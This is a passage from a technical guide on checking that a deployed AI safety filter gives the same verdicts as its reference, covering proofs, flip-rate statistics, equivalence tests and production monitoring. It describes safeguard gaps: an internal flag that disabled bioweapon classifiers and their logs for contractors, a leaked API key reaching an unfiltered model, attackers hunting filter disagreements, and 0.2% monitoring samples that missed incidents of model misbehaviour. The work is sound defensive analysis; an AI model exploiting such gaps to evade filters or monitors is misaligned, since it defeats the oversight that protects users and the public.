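The team has both sets of weights, so it can use the actual errors instead of their maximum. Uniform errors have an average size of 0.002, which lowers the limit from 4 to about 2. Someone who could set every input freely could reach this limit. An attacker controls only the text, which can produce only some combinations of inputs, so the largest movement they can cause may be much smaller. The typical figure isn't safe to rely on, because Kaya's experiments showed that real quantization errors can push a whole class of messages in one direction.

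More layers make the limit looser still. If each of 12 layers could at worst double a difference in its input, a difference in the first layer's input could grow by a factor of 4,096. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, say that limits of this kind become too loose to be informative for deep transformers.

### A proof about a guard classifier's last layer

Kezins and colleagues avoid this problem by analysing only the last layer of each network. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to detect harmful text. The last layer of each computes a weighted sum of the activations it receives, adds a constant and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1.

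They collected the activations for 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around them, which gives every activation a lower and an upper limit. To find the lowest score in the box, set each activation to its lower limit where its weight is positive and to its upper limit where its weight is negative. If this score is above the threshold, the last layer flags every point in the box.

For example, suppose the sum is 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5, with h₁ between 0.5 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 2. The minimum is 2 × 0.5 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, which converts to a score of about 0.38, so the box fails at a threshold of 0.5.

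Every box failed for all three classifiers, including smaller boxes around clusters of similar texts. A failure means that at least one point in the box scores below the threshold, but that point may not correspond to any text. Kezins and colleagues also ran the classifiers on the texts used to build the boxes and found that some scored between 0.002 and 0.070. A box that contains such a text must fail, so running the classifier on the 10,000 texts would have been enough to show the weakness.

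They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the activations and calculated the share of each distribution that scored above the threshold, which was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These percentages are a poor guide to how well the classifiers work. On 200 test messages, the Llama classifier was right 98.5% of the time and the GPT-2 classifier only 80%.

The study checks a filter against a definition of harm, not against another implementation. If a box of activations passed the check, the filter's last layer would be guaranteed to flag every activation in that box. The earlier layers could still map some harmful messages outside it, and a deployed copy could still give different verdicts. Even if two copies both passed, they could disagree on messages whose activations fall outside the box.

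The same arithmetic could help with equivalence, though Kezins and colleagues don't use it that way. If only the last layer changes, with its weights going from w to w′ and its constant from b to b′, the difference before the final conversion is (w′ − w)·h + (b′ − b). This is also a weighted sum, so its largest value over a box is just as easy to calculate. For a simple probe, that layer is the entire filter, so a team could prove a limit on the difference between a probe and its quantized version, as long as both receive the same activations and the team adds an allowance for rounding.

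### What a team can prove today

| Part of the filter | What a proof can cover | What the team still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and verdict logic | Every input, including overflow | Whether the assumptions about scores hold in service |
| Fixed rules | Every text, if the patterns are simple enough | Code that the proof describes only on paper |
| Clean-up of single characters | Every character, by trying all 1.1 million code points | Steps in which neighbouring characters interact |
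| Tokenizer | Single steps, but none of the systems above covers a whole tokenizer | Complete messages, including long ones |
| Model graph and GPU routines | The same formula over real numbers | Rounding, batching, different chips and any rule that was only tested |
| Quantized weights | A limit for a probe or a last layer | Flips caused by the rest of the model |
| Written reasoning | Nothing useful about the final verdict | Complete runs |

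Proofs are most useful for rules and verdict logic, because the code is usually short and a fault there can flip a verdict however far the score is from the threshold. Cedar's developers similarly proved properties of a short model and tested the production code against it. Translation validation can go further by covering the code that actually runs, if the team repeats the check after every build.

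A proof about the model's graph is useful when a team changes inference engines or splits a filter across chips. It can expose a missing operation that short test messages would never reveal. But it can't give a flip rate, so the team still has to run both versions on real messages and count how often their decisions differ.

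## How many tests an equivalence claim needs

Counting flips on a set of test messages gives the exact flip rate for those messages. But users will send different ones, so an equivalence claim has to put an upper limit on the flip rate for untested messages. The number of tests this takes depends on how low the limit is, how the team chose the test messages, and whether the claim is about individual verdicts or only average accuracy.

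### When no test shows a flip

Suppose the true flip rate is p, and the team draws n messages independently and at random from those the claim covers. Each message has a 1 − p chance of not flipping, so the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a test without flips would happen less than one time in 20. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

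p ≈ 3/n

A team that sees no flips in 3,000 tests can therefore claim a flip rate below 1 in 1,000. Claiming a rate below one in a million takes about three million tests with no flips. For 99% confidence, these counts rise to about 4,600 and 4.6 million. *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* (2017) calls this design a zero-acceptance experiment and describes it as standard for disease control in animal facilities, where a single infected animal means failure.

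If some messages do flip, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the value of p at which the chance of seeing that many flips or fewer falls to 5%. For one flip, solving (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 4.7/n.

| Flips | 95% upper limit | Tests for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Tests for a limit of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 | 3.0 million |
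| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17,000 | 17.0 million |

Software often reports a two-sided interval instead, whose upper end after no flips is 3.7/n.

A plan that allows no flips can fail a good filter. Suppose the limit is one in a million and the true rate is a tenth of that. With three million tests and no flips allowed, the filter passes only 74% of the time. If the team instead plans 4.7 million tests and allows one flip, the filter passes 92% of the time.

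Estimating a rate takes more tests than showing that it is below a given limit. According to *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021), estimating a rate of one in a million to within about half its value takes 15 to 17.5 million trials, depending on the confidence interval formula.

### Ten versions of one text are not ten tests

Frost's test of the streaming filter found no mismatches in 100,000 random cases. The cases were not independent, as the 3/n rule requires, because they came from only 10,000 texts, each split in ten ways. If they had been independent, the 95% upper limit on the mismatch rate would be 3 in 100,000.

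Counting texts is safer than counting single cases. A text is bad if any of its ten versions causes a mismatch. Frost found no bad texts among 10,000, so the upper limit is about 3 bad texts in 10,000. The mismatch rate for single cases can't exceed the share of bad texts, so the same limit is safe for cases.

The ten versions of each text count as somewhere between one and ten independent tests. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent cases by dividing the total by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of cases per text and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ were 0.5, the 100,000 cases would be equivalent to about 18,000 independent ones. But ρ can't be estimated from a test with no mismatches, so it is better to report the cautious figure, which counts each text once.

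Both limits apply only to texts from Frost's generator, and Frost describes the tests as "finite and generator-dependent". The generator also started from a fixed seed, so running it again unchanged would produce the same texts and add no evidence about new ones.

If TokTier's sixty million synthetic checks were independent draws, they would limit the error rate to one in 20 million. That limit could be correct for the strings the generator produces, but those strings never included the characters that TokTier mishandled.

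### Why a sample of traffic can mislead

Real traffic avoids the generator problem, but most of it is harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a team tests a million random requests without seeing a flip. The flip rate over all traffic is below 3 in a million. But the sample contains only about 100 harmful requests, so the upper limit on their flip rate is 3 in 100. The deployed filter could allow one in 40 of the harmful messages that the reference blocks, and the test would still have a fair chance of finding no flips.

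To show that flips affect at most 0.1% of harmful messages, the team needs to test about 3,000 harmful messages without seeing a flip. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, they would have to collect about 30 million requests.

Keeping only the requests that the reference blocks doesn't solve the problem. If the reference wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, a million requests produce about 10,000 wrong blocks and at most 100 right ones, so about 99% of the blocked requests are harmless.

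### Stratified sampling

A better method is to divide the messages into groups, called strata, and test many messages from the groups that matter most. For a safety filter, it makes sense to group messages by a combination of the type of harm, the language, and how close the reference score is to the threshold. The team has to assign messages to groups before comparing verdicts, because grouping them by the result would bias the estimate.

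The test then contains far too many difficult messages, so the team has to reweight the results. Let W₁, W₂ and so on be each group's share of traffic, and f₁, f₂ and so on the flip rates seen in the groups. The estimated flip rate for all traffic is

F = W₁f₁ + W₂f₂ + …

The example below is invented.

| Group | Share of traffic | Messages tested | Flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, far from threshold | 95% | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |
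| English, near threshold | 1% | 4,000 | 200 | 5% |
| Swahili, far from threshold | 3.8% | 4,000 | 4 | 0.1% |
| Swahili, near threshold | 0.2% | 2,000 | 160 | 8% |

Without reweighting, the flip rate is 364 out of 20,000, or 1.8%. The weighted rate is (0.01 × 0.05) + (0.038 × 0.001) + (0.002 × 0.08), or about 0.07%. Within Swahili traffic, the rate is about 0.5%, roughly ten times the English rate.

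The estimate also needs an upper limit. A simple, cautious method is to calculate a limit for each group and add them up using the same weights. With four groups, each limit should have a 1.25% chance of being wrong, which keeps the total chance of error to at most 5%. The combined limit here is about 0.13%. Almost a third of that comes from the first group, which had no flips but makes up 95% of the traffic. To lower the combined limit, the team should test more messages from that group as well as the difficult messages.

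When the only aim is to detect a loss of accuracy, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend removing questions whose answers are unlikely to flip between right and wrong. They ran a model ten times with some randomness on a large set of exam questions, then dropped those it always got right or always got wrong, which almost halved the test. The remaining questions still accounted for 2,116 of the 2,472 flips between the original model and a 4-bit version.

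The other 356 flips were on questions that the procedure had classified as safe to drop. A team that wants to limit the flip rate should therefore test fewer of the easy messages but still include some, because otherwise the test results would put no limit on how many of those messages could flip.

If the team takes harmful messages from a published collection, the flip rate applies only to that collection, and real attackers may write differently. The share of each type of harm in traffic is usually an estimate, so the team should repeat the calculation with higher and lower shares.

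### McNemar's test

Some teams promise only that accuracy hasn't changed, which allows flips as long as the gains and losses in correct answers balance. As before, b is the number of messages that only the reference gets right, and c is the number that only the deployed version gets right.

McNemar's test checks whether the gap between b and c is larger than chance would explain. If the two versions are equally accurate, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. If the reference is right in 10 of 12 flips, that is fairly good evidence that the deployed version is worse, because the chance of 10 or more heads in 12 tosses is 79/4,096, or 1.9%. With more flips, a common shortcut is to calculate (b − c)²/(b + c) and call the difference significant if the result exceeds 3.84.

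The coin-toss calculation is exact but somewhat insensitive. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* recommends the shortcut or a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. In the example, the mid-p version lowers the figure from 1.9% to 1.1%.

Messages that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the test. Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing and comparing two overall accuracy figures overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 for a typical model, with accuracy near 50% and a flip rate near 10%.

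Their experiments also show why a filter team needs more than McNemar's test. When they ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,282 questions, rerunning the same command switched 1.3% of answers between right and wrong. Changing the engine or the number or type of GPUs switched 2.4 to 2.8%. None of these caused a detectable loss of accuracy.

Two 8-bit versions of the model had almost the same flip rate but different accuracy. One flipped 8.7% of the scores with no detectable loss of accuracy. The other, which also used 8-bit numbers for the attention cache and attention calculations, flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 percentage points of accuracy (p = 0.00002). Kübler and colleagues reasonably conclude that flips alone are a poor sign of lost quality. But if the first version were a safety filter required to preserve individual verdicts, it would have failed on more than one message in 12.

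### No significant difference is not equivalence

A McNemar test may find no significant difference only because the sample was too small. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) describes a pilot study in which two versions of a model disagreed on 25% of 200 mathematics problems, yet the p-value was 0.67. Detecting a difference would have taken about 4,900 problems. A team that treated "not significant" as "equivalent" could pass almost any filter by testing very few messages.

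To show equivalence, the team must first state D, the largest change in accuracy it will accept. It then runs two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether the data rule out a loss of D or more, and the other tests whether they rule out a gain of D or more. The versions count as equivalent only if the data rule out both.

This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −D and +D. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests has a 5% chance of error. It extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the measured change. If the flip rate is F and the accuracy change is small, the standard error is about √(F/n).

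In the invented results below, 2% of verdicts flip and accuracy falls by 0.2 points in all three tests. The allowed difference is 0.5 points.

| Messages | b | c | 90% interval, in points | McNemar p-value | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 9 | −0.94 to +0.54 | 0.65 | undecided |
| 10,000 | 110 | 90 | −0.43 to +0.03 | 0.16 | equivalent |
| 100,000 | 1,100 | 900 | −0.27 to −0.13 | below 0.001 | equivalent, but detectably worse |

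In the last row, the test is large enough to show both that there is a loss and that it is smaller than the team's limit.

*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), a puzzle benchmark from August 2026, tested language models on logic puzzles in English and Korean, with a difference of up to 10 percentage points between the languages set in advance as acceptable. On the 900 puzzles that existed in both languages, all 12 models analyzed passed the equivalence test. McNemar's test still found differences between the languages for four of the models, the largest being 4.8 points.

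Allowing a difference of 10 points made sense there because the benchmark defines its difficulty levels to within 10 points. That allowance would be far too large for a safety filter. If the allowed difference had been 5 points, the model with the 4.8-point gap would have failed, because its confidence interval extends well beyond 5.

The choice of D, the allowed difference, can determine the result by itself. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI mathematics tutors, made 15 comparisons with 530 cases in each condition. Only three showed equivalence when D was 5 points, but all 15 did when D was 10.

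That makes it tempting to choose D after seeing the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) handles this well by reporting the smallest difference its data can rule out and stating that this is not a claim of equivalence. A filter team that forgot to state D in advance can do the same, then run a new test with D fixed.

Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, taken from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None had an allowed difference set in advance, and ten were expressed only in words such as "negligible". Singh also analysed 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals. With an allowed difference of 2 points, about 7% showed equivalence and 23% showed a significant difference. About 71% showed neither, so the tests were too small to settle the question. In 145 comparisons the two accuracy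 figures were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

### Calculating the number of pairs

A team can calculate in advance how large an equivalence test must be to have, for example, a 90% chance of succeeding when the two versions are equally accurate. This chance is called power.

The test succeeds if the measured change is at least 1.645 standard errors inside both limits. A normally distributed estimate falls within 1.645 standard errors of its true value 90% of the time, and the true value here is zero. The distance from zero to each limit must therefore be 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 standard errors. Setting D = 3.29 × √(F/n) and solving for n gives

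n = 10.8 × F / D²

If 2% of verdicts flip and the allowed difference is 0.5 percentage points, the test needs n = 10.8 × 0.02 / 0.005², or about 8,700 pairs of verdicts. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| Original plan | 8,700 |
| Rule out only a loss, not a gain | 6,900 |
| Deployed version is really 0.2 points worse | 19,000 |
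| Allowed difference of 0.25 points | 35,000 |
| Flip rate of 12%, the median in Singh's comparisons | 52,000 |
| Separate messages for each version, both 90% accurate | 78,000 messages for each |

Assuming no true difference is optimistic for a compressed filter, so 8,700 tests is close to a minimum. A team that expects a small loss should account for it when choosing the number of tests.

Singh's published tables are too optimistic for a different reason. They aim for 80% power, but their formula accounts for the estimate being too far off in only one direction, and an equivalence test can fail in either. If there is no true difference, a test with the number of questions they list would succeed only about 60% of the time. For a flip rate of 12% and an allowed difference of 2 points, Singh gives 1,855 questions, but 80% power requires about 2,570.

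The paired test needs little human labelling. Only flips affect b and c, so reviewers have to judge only those messages, about 170 of the 8,700 in the original plan. If flips are very rare, the team may need no labels, because accuracy can't change by more than the flip rate. For example, 600 tests without a flip put the flip rate below 0.5%, so any change in accuracy is also below 0.5 points.

### Ruling out a loss on harmful messages

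The second row of the table describes a non-inferiority test. It uses only one of the two one-sided tests, so the deployed filter may be better than the reference by any amount but must not be worse by D or more. This suits a team that wants to know whether the deployed filter protects users as well as the reference does, but it doesn't show that the two give the same verdicts.

Average accuracy over all traffic is the wrong measure for an equivalence claim. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that stopped blocking harmful requests altogether would lose at most 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, so it could pass a test that allows a loss of 0.5 points.

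The team should therefore run one test on only harmful messages, and another on harmless ones to check for extra wrong blocks. If the deployed filter and the specification disagree on 2% of harmful messages, the team needs about 6,900 harmful messages to show that the share of misses rises by less than 0.5 percentage points. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, getting that many from ordinary traffic would take about 69 million requests, so most teams will have to use collected or specially written examples and limit the claim to what those examples cover.

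A claim about several languages needs a full-sized test in each one. If a team claims equivalence in 20 languages and requires every test to pass, the requirement doesn't make a false pass more likely, so each test can keep its usual 5% error rate. But if each test has 90% power and the results are independent, all 20 will pass only 12% of the time, even if the filter is a perfect copy of the reference. To raise that chance to 90%, the original plan would need about 15,700 pairs in each language.

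### Testing again after seeing the result

The formulas assume that the team fixed the number of tests in advance. Suppose a team plans three million tests to show a flip rate below one in a million, and sees one flip. The earlier table gives 4.7 million tests for one flip, so the team runs another 1.7 million and sees no more flips. The extra tests give the filter a second chance to pass, so if its true flip rate is exactly one in a million, it has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

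Testing fresh samples until one passes is worse, because five attempts raise the chance of a false pass to about 23%.

A simple remedy is to decide on the number of looks beforehand and divide the 5% among them. With five looks, each gets 1%, and the limit after no flips rises from 3/n to 4.6/n. *Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion* (2013) develops more refined stopping rules, including one based on a planned series of Clopper–Pearson intervals. These are useful when each test takes a lot of time or money and testing could stop early if the filter is very good or very bad.

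Repairing the filter raises a similar problem. If engineers find a flip, fix its cause and rerun the same messages, a result without flips shows that the repair worked on those messages. It doesn't support a 3/n limit, because the engineers used the same messages to find the fault. Claiming that limit for the repaired filter requires testing it on a new random sample.

Small differences can also add up over several versions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* points out that a limit on one change doesn't limit the total after many. If each of ten successive versions scores 0.4 points lower than the one before, every comparison could pass with an allowed difference of 0.5, but the total loss would be 4 points. Comparing each version with the original reference avoids this.

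### Very rare flips

Three million tests equal about seven hours of traffic for a service that handles ten million messages a day. Even if the flip rate is below one in a million, that service could still have up to ten flips a day.

Limiting the flip rate to one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a flip, which is 300 days of this service's traffic. The team can test faster with recorded or generated messages if it has enough computers, but the filter, the serving stack or the traffic will probably change before the team can collect that many independent real messages.

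A Bayesian calculation suggests that even a long test without failures supports confident predictions only about a period of service shorter than the test. Suppose that before testing, every flip rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely, and that n tests then showed no flips. The chance that the next n messages also show no flips is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. For the next n/10 messages, it is about 91%.

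A team that starts with good reasons to expect a very low flip rate will reach a more favourable answer. But most of its confidence then comes from those reasons, which need their own evidence, such as a proof that covers the code in question or a demonstration that both versions do exactly the same arithmetic. Without such evidence, the team shouldn't claim a limit of one in a billion.

### Faults that have not appeared yet

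When a test reveals flips, the team usually fixes the causes and wants to know how many other causes remain. Ecologists face a similar problem when a survey hasn't found every species in a forest. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of species seen exactly once.

To see why, suppose s causes appeared in exactly one of the n tests. If we set aside one test at random, the chance that it revealed a cause the others missed is s/n. The chance that the next test reveals a new cause is therefore also about s/n.

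Suppose that 200,000 random messages produce 900 flips, and engineers trace them to 40 causes, 12 of which appeared only once. About 12/200,000 of messages, or 6 in 100,000, would flip for a reason nobody has seen yet. In a service with ten million messages a day, that is about 600 flips a day even after the team fixes all 40 known causes.

If every cause appeared at least twice, the estimate is zero, but this doesn't prove that no other causes remain. A fault that affects one message in 200,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 200,000 tests. The estimate also depends on how engineers group flips into causes, which is hard for rounding errors.

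The calculation assumes that every test comes from the same source. Many fuzzers break this assumption because they mostly try variations of inputs that have already produced something interesting. To use the estimate, a team should run a separate random sample alongside the fuzzer.

### People who search for disagreements

None of these limits applies to attackers, because they don't send random messages. A flip that affects one message in a billion may be easy to find for someone who understands its cause, such as a normalization step missing from the deployed version. If attackers reuse and share that message, the flip rate in actual traffic rises even though neither version of the filter has changed.

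A team can imitate attackers by searching for flips, but it shouldn't report the result as a flip rate, because the search doesn't sample messages at random. It can instead make a claim that others can check, such as "A search with this method, these starting messages and two million comparisons found no message that the reference blocks and the deployed version allows."

The team can measure how good the search is by planting faults. For example, engineers could make 20 copies of the deployed filter, each with a different small error, and run the search on all of them without telling the searchers what the errors are. If the search finds 18, the 95% lower confidence limit on its success rate is about 72% for faults of that kind. It could still miss an error nobody thought to plant, but a search that finds only five of the 20 is too weak to support an equivalence claim.

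### From claim to evidence

The numbers below assume independent tests and 95% confidence, and the accuracy tests assume a flip rate of 2% and no true difference.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 messages in this traffic flip | Random sample of the traffic | 3,000 with no flips, or 4,700 with one |
| Fewer than one in a million flip | Random sample of the traffic | 3 million with no flips, or 4.7 million with one |
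| Fewer than 1% of harmful messages flip | Random sample of harmful messages | 300 with no flips |
| Accuracy changed by less than 0.5 points | Paired equivalence test, with D stated in advance | 8,700 pairs for 90% power |
| The share of misses rose by less than 0.5 points | Non-inferiority test on harmful messages | 6,900 pairs for 90% power |
| Accuracy changed by less than 0.5 points in each of 20 languages | Separate equivalence test in each language | 15,700 pairs per language for 90% power overall |
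| Both versions give the same verdict on every possible message | Proof, or a test of every input if there are few enough | No number of random tests is enough |
| A stated search found no flips | Record of the method, starting messages and number of comparisons, plus results on planted faults | Whatever the search used, with no flip rate attached |

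## Checking the filter in production

Comparing a deployed filter with its reference can't reveal requests that never reach either one, because the two can still match on every message they receive. For example, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and judge their answers.

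### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic disclosed this on 14 August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026), and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes the main passages. Roughly 50,000 people used the platforms in that period and generated about 133 million exchanges, or some 400,000 a day. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic concedes that a threat actor could probably have got hired at one of them, for example as a red-teamer, someone paid to try to break a model's safeguards.

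The cause was a flag, an on/off setting attached to a request. Anthropic meant it only for internal use, but the contractors' requests included it too. It switched off both the blocking and the log of messages that the classifiers would have flagged. If it had switched off only the blocking, the log would have filled with dangerous requests that the model had answered, and someone would probably have noticed. With both off, the log looked as it would have if no contractor had asked anything dangerous.

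After finding the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 transcripts and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with content that might have both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

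That is more reassuring about the 62 transcripts than about the red-teaming ones. Reviewing 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts and finding nothing is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with about 34 concerning transcripts among the 378. Anthropic also thinks a threat actor could have used a red-teaming job as cover. The review looked for misuse and did not count missed blocks. To count those, Anthropic would have to run the original classifiers over the same transcripts.

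Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still changed its February 2026 risk rating from "very low" to "low", because that assessment had not considered the feedback platforms. It also now believes there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This second revision seems more important, because the harmless outcome depended on who happened to use the platforms, and other faults could stay hidden in the same way.

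### What the 2025 plan required

Anthropic had planned for a similar problem in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published the month the gap opened. The company committed to inventorying its deployed models "across different surfaces" and assessing whether it could still provide real-time classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring on each. The report also described ongoing tests of whether the safeguards performed consistently across product surfaces.

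The plan exempted some users from the classifiers, but only after Anthropic had manually reviewed their organisation's legitimacy and information security. The flag exempted 50,000 people without that review.

According to a footnote in the plan, if the output classifiers go down and the model answers harmful requests instead of returning an error, Anthropic would treat the period as somewhat like one in which a universal jailbreak is available, though worse. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly any question in a field. Anthropic expected such outages to be rare, but the one on the feedback platforms lasted for the whole eleven months.

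The plan therefore contained roughly the right checks. The failure most likely happened because the checks started from a list of products, and a platform for collecting training data isn't obviously a product.

### Counting requests from the model's side

It is safer to compile the list of routes from the logs of the servers that run the model. These servers can record which program sent each request, so their logs would cover contractors' tools, test rigs, forgotten prototypes and routes that nobody intended, as well as products. The Next Web describes a separate incident in which contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers set to block.

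For each route, the team then compares the number of replies the model generated with the number of verdicts the filter returned, taking the two counts from independent logs. The figures below are for one day at an invented service.

| Route | Replies generated | Filter verdicts | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | 6,200,000 | 6,200,000 | 3,100 |
| Phone app | 3,400,000 | 3,399,880 | 1,650 |
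| Contractors' platform | 400,000 | 0 | 0 |

The 120 missing verdicts in the phone app could be requests on which the filter timed out. The 400,000 missing verdicts on the contractors' platform mean that the filter isn't there. An operator whose dashboard showed only the last column couldn't tell whether the filter was missing or the contractors were well behaved, because either would produce very few blocks.

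Engineers can also make the model server refuse any request that doesn't arrive with a fresh record of an "allow" verdict for that exact text. A request that skips the filter then causes an error that users complain about, rather than passing unnoticed. Exempt users still need access, so the software should issue them records marked "exempt", which someone can count.

### Fixed test messages on every route

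Matching counts prove that something returned a verdict each time. To check that the right filter returned it, a program sends the same small set of messages through every route, perhaps once an hour, and compares the verdicts with the reference's.

The set should include some messages that the reference blocks by a wide margin and some that it allows by a wide margin, so that ordinary rounding can't change the expected answer. It should also include a few that test for faults from earlier sections, such as a Russian phrase from the blocklist, an accented word in both encodings, and a request that ends just before the length limit.

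A chatbot may refuse a harmful test message without any help from the filter, and from outside the two kinds of refusal can look alike. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by also sending a harmless nonsense sentence that any chatbot would answer but that the filter has a special rule to block. If an answer comes back, the filter didn't run or didn't take effect. But the sentence tests only its own rule and would still be blocked if the filter's learned model had the wrong weights, so testing requires both types of message.

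The software must handle test requests the same way it handles real ones. If they come from an employee's account, they may carry the internal flag and skip the filter, or they may lack a flag that real contractors' requests carry. Six on/off flags give 64 combinations, so sending two messages for each combination on 20 routes takes 2,560 requests, which a computer can send in a few minutes. The test program should also check that each expected block appears in the log, because Anthropic's flag removed the log entries along with the blocks.

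Sending a daily test message that the filter should block on the feedback platforms would have exposed the gap on the first day, but someone would have had to put those platforms on the list.

A safeguard can also fail on one deployment surface while working on the others. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a cybersecurity writer's reading of Anthropic's report, describes a bug in a tool that paraphrases some of a model's visible reasoning to make the model harder to copy. The bug made the tool less effective on a single surface for a few days after the launch of Claude Fable 5.

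### Faults that reach only some requests

An hourly test on each route can miss a fault that affects a small share of requests. Anthropic had several such faults in 2025, though in its main models rather than in a filter. According to the company's status page, quoted in Willison (2025), one bug degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a larger effect from 29 August. A separate bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September.

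According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company later found that the second bug had also affected Claude Opus 3. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, it announced that it had identified the root causes.

Suppose one filter server in 100 has a similar fault, and the service assigns requests to servers at random. Each test message has a 1% chance of reaching the faulty server, so a 95% chance of reaching it takes about 300 messages. At one message an hour, that is twelve and a half days. If the service always sends the same client to the same server, 300 messages from one client may test only that server.

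It is better to run the whole test set directly on each server before that server accepts real requests. The team should still send some test messages through the public endpoint, since a direct test skips the software that chooses the server.

### Shadow runs

A shadow run sends a copy of a real request to the reference while the user gets the deployed version's verdict. It covers messages that nobody thought to put in a test set. The work goes in this order:

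1. Software at the entrance to the service picks a random sample of requests, before the filter has seen them.
2. It saves the raw bytes, the route and the flags.
3. The deployed filter handles the request as usual, and the software adds its score and verdict to the record.
4. The reference scores the saved bytes later, in its stated configuration.
5. A program compares the two results, and engineers investigate the flips.

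The first step matters because a sample taken inside the filter can't contain requests that bypassed it. If the filter reads replies, the software also has to save the chatbot's reply.

If the reference takes ten times as much computation per message as the deployed version, running it on a 0.1% sample adds only about 1% to the filter's total computation. Frost's verification mode, which runs both matchers on everything, makes sense only where the reference takes as little computation as a pattern matcher.

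A shadow run finds a new fault sooner when the fault flips more messages. If the service handles ten million messages a day, a 0.1% sample contains 10,000 of them. A fault that flips one message in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing in the sample within about seven hours. A fault that flips one in 100,000 takes 30 days to reach the same chance, and by then the service has made about 3,000 wrong decisions.

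A team can shorten the wait by sampling some messages more heavily, such as those that score near the threshold or come from a new route, and reweighting the results. But the sampling rates may end up lowest where problems are most likely. Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal AI use is an example, although it looks for misbehaviour by models rather than filter flips. According to rud.is, the company checks some internal traffic in full and other traffic at 0.2% or less, and the cybersecurity incidents that led it to raise its misalignment rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, a monitor that samples messages independently has about a 2% chance of sampling any part of a ten-message incident.

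Some customers' contracts forbid the company from storing their messages. For those customers, the reference has to score the sample immediately, in memory, and the company can keep only the two scores and verdicts. Engineers will know that a flip occurred but won't have the message that caused it, so they should try to reproduce the flip from other sources.

### Hashes of everything that affects a verdict

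A hash of the filter's files shows whether a server has the version that the team tested. Each filter server can compute this hash at start-up and attach it to every verdict it returns. An unexpected hash then indicates that the server has the wrong version.

Most of the faults in earlier sections were outside the model's weights, so engineers should hash the weights together with the tokenizer files, the template, the policy text, the threshold, the length limit, the decoding settings, and the versions of the libraries and the programming language. They should hash what the program has actually loaded. In the KinyaMed case, a missing tokenizer produced no error at loading, so a hash of the files that the package was supposed to contain would not have revealed the fault.

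If the template inserts the current date, as the one for Llama 3.2 does, a hash of the finished text will change every day and set off false alarms. Hashing the template before the software fills it in avoids this, but the model's input will still change daily unless the team uses a fixed date.

Two copies of the filter with matching file hashes can still give different scores, because the batch and the chip affect rounding. Matching hashes also don't show that the service calls the filter. Every file on Anthropic's classifier servers could have been correct throughout the eleven months.

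### Gradual release

Even after thorough tests, a team shouldn't switch all its traffic to a new version at once. It can start with shadow runs, in which the old version makes the decisions and the new one only records what it would have done. The new version then takes over 1% of traffic, and larger shares if nothing goes wrong.

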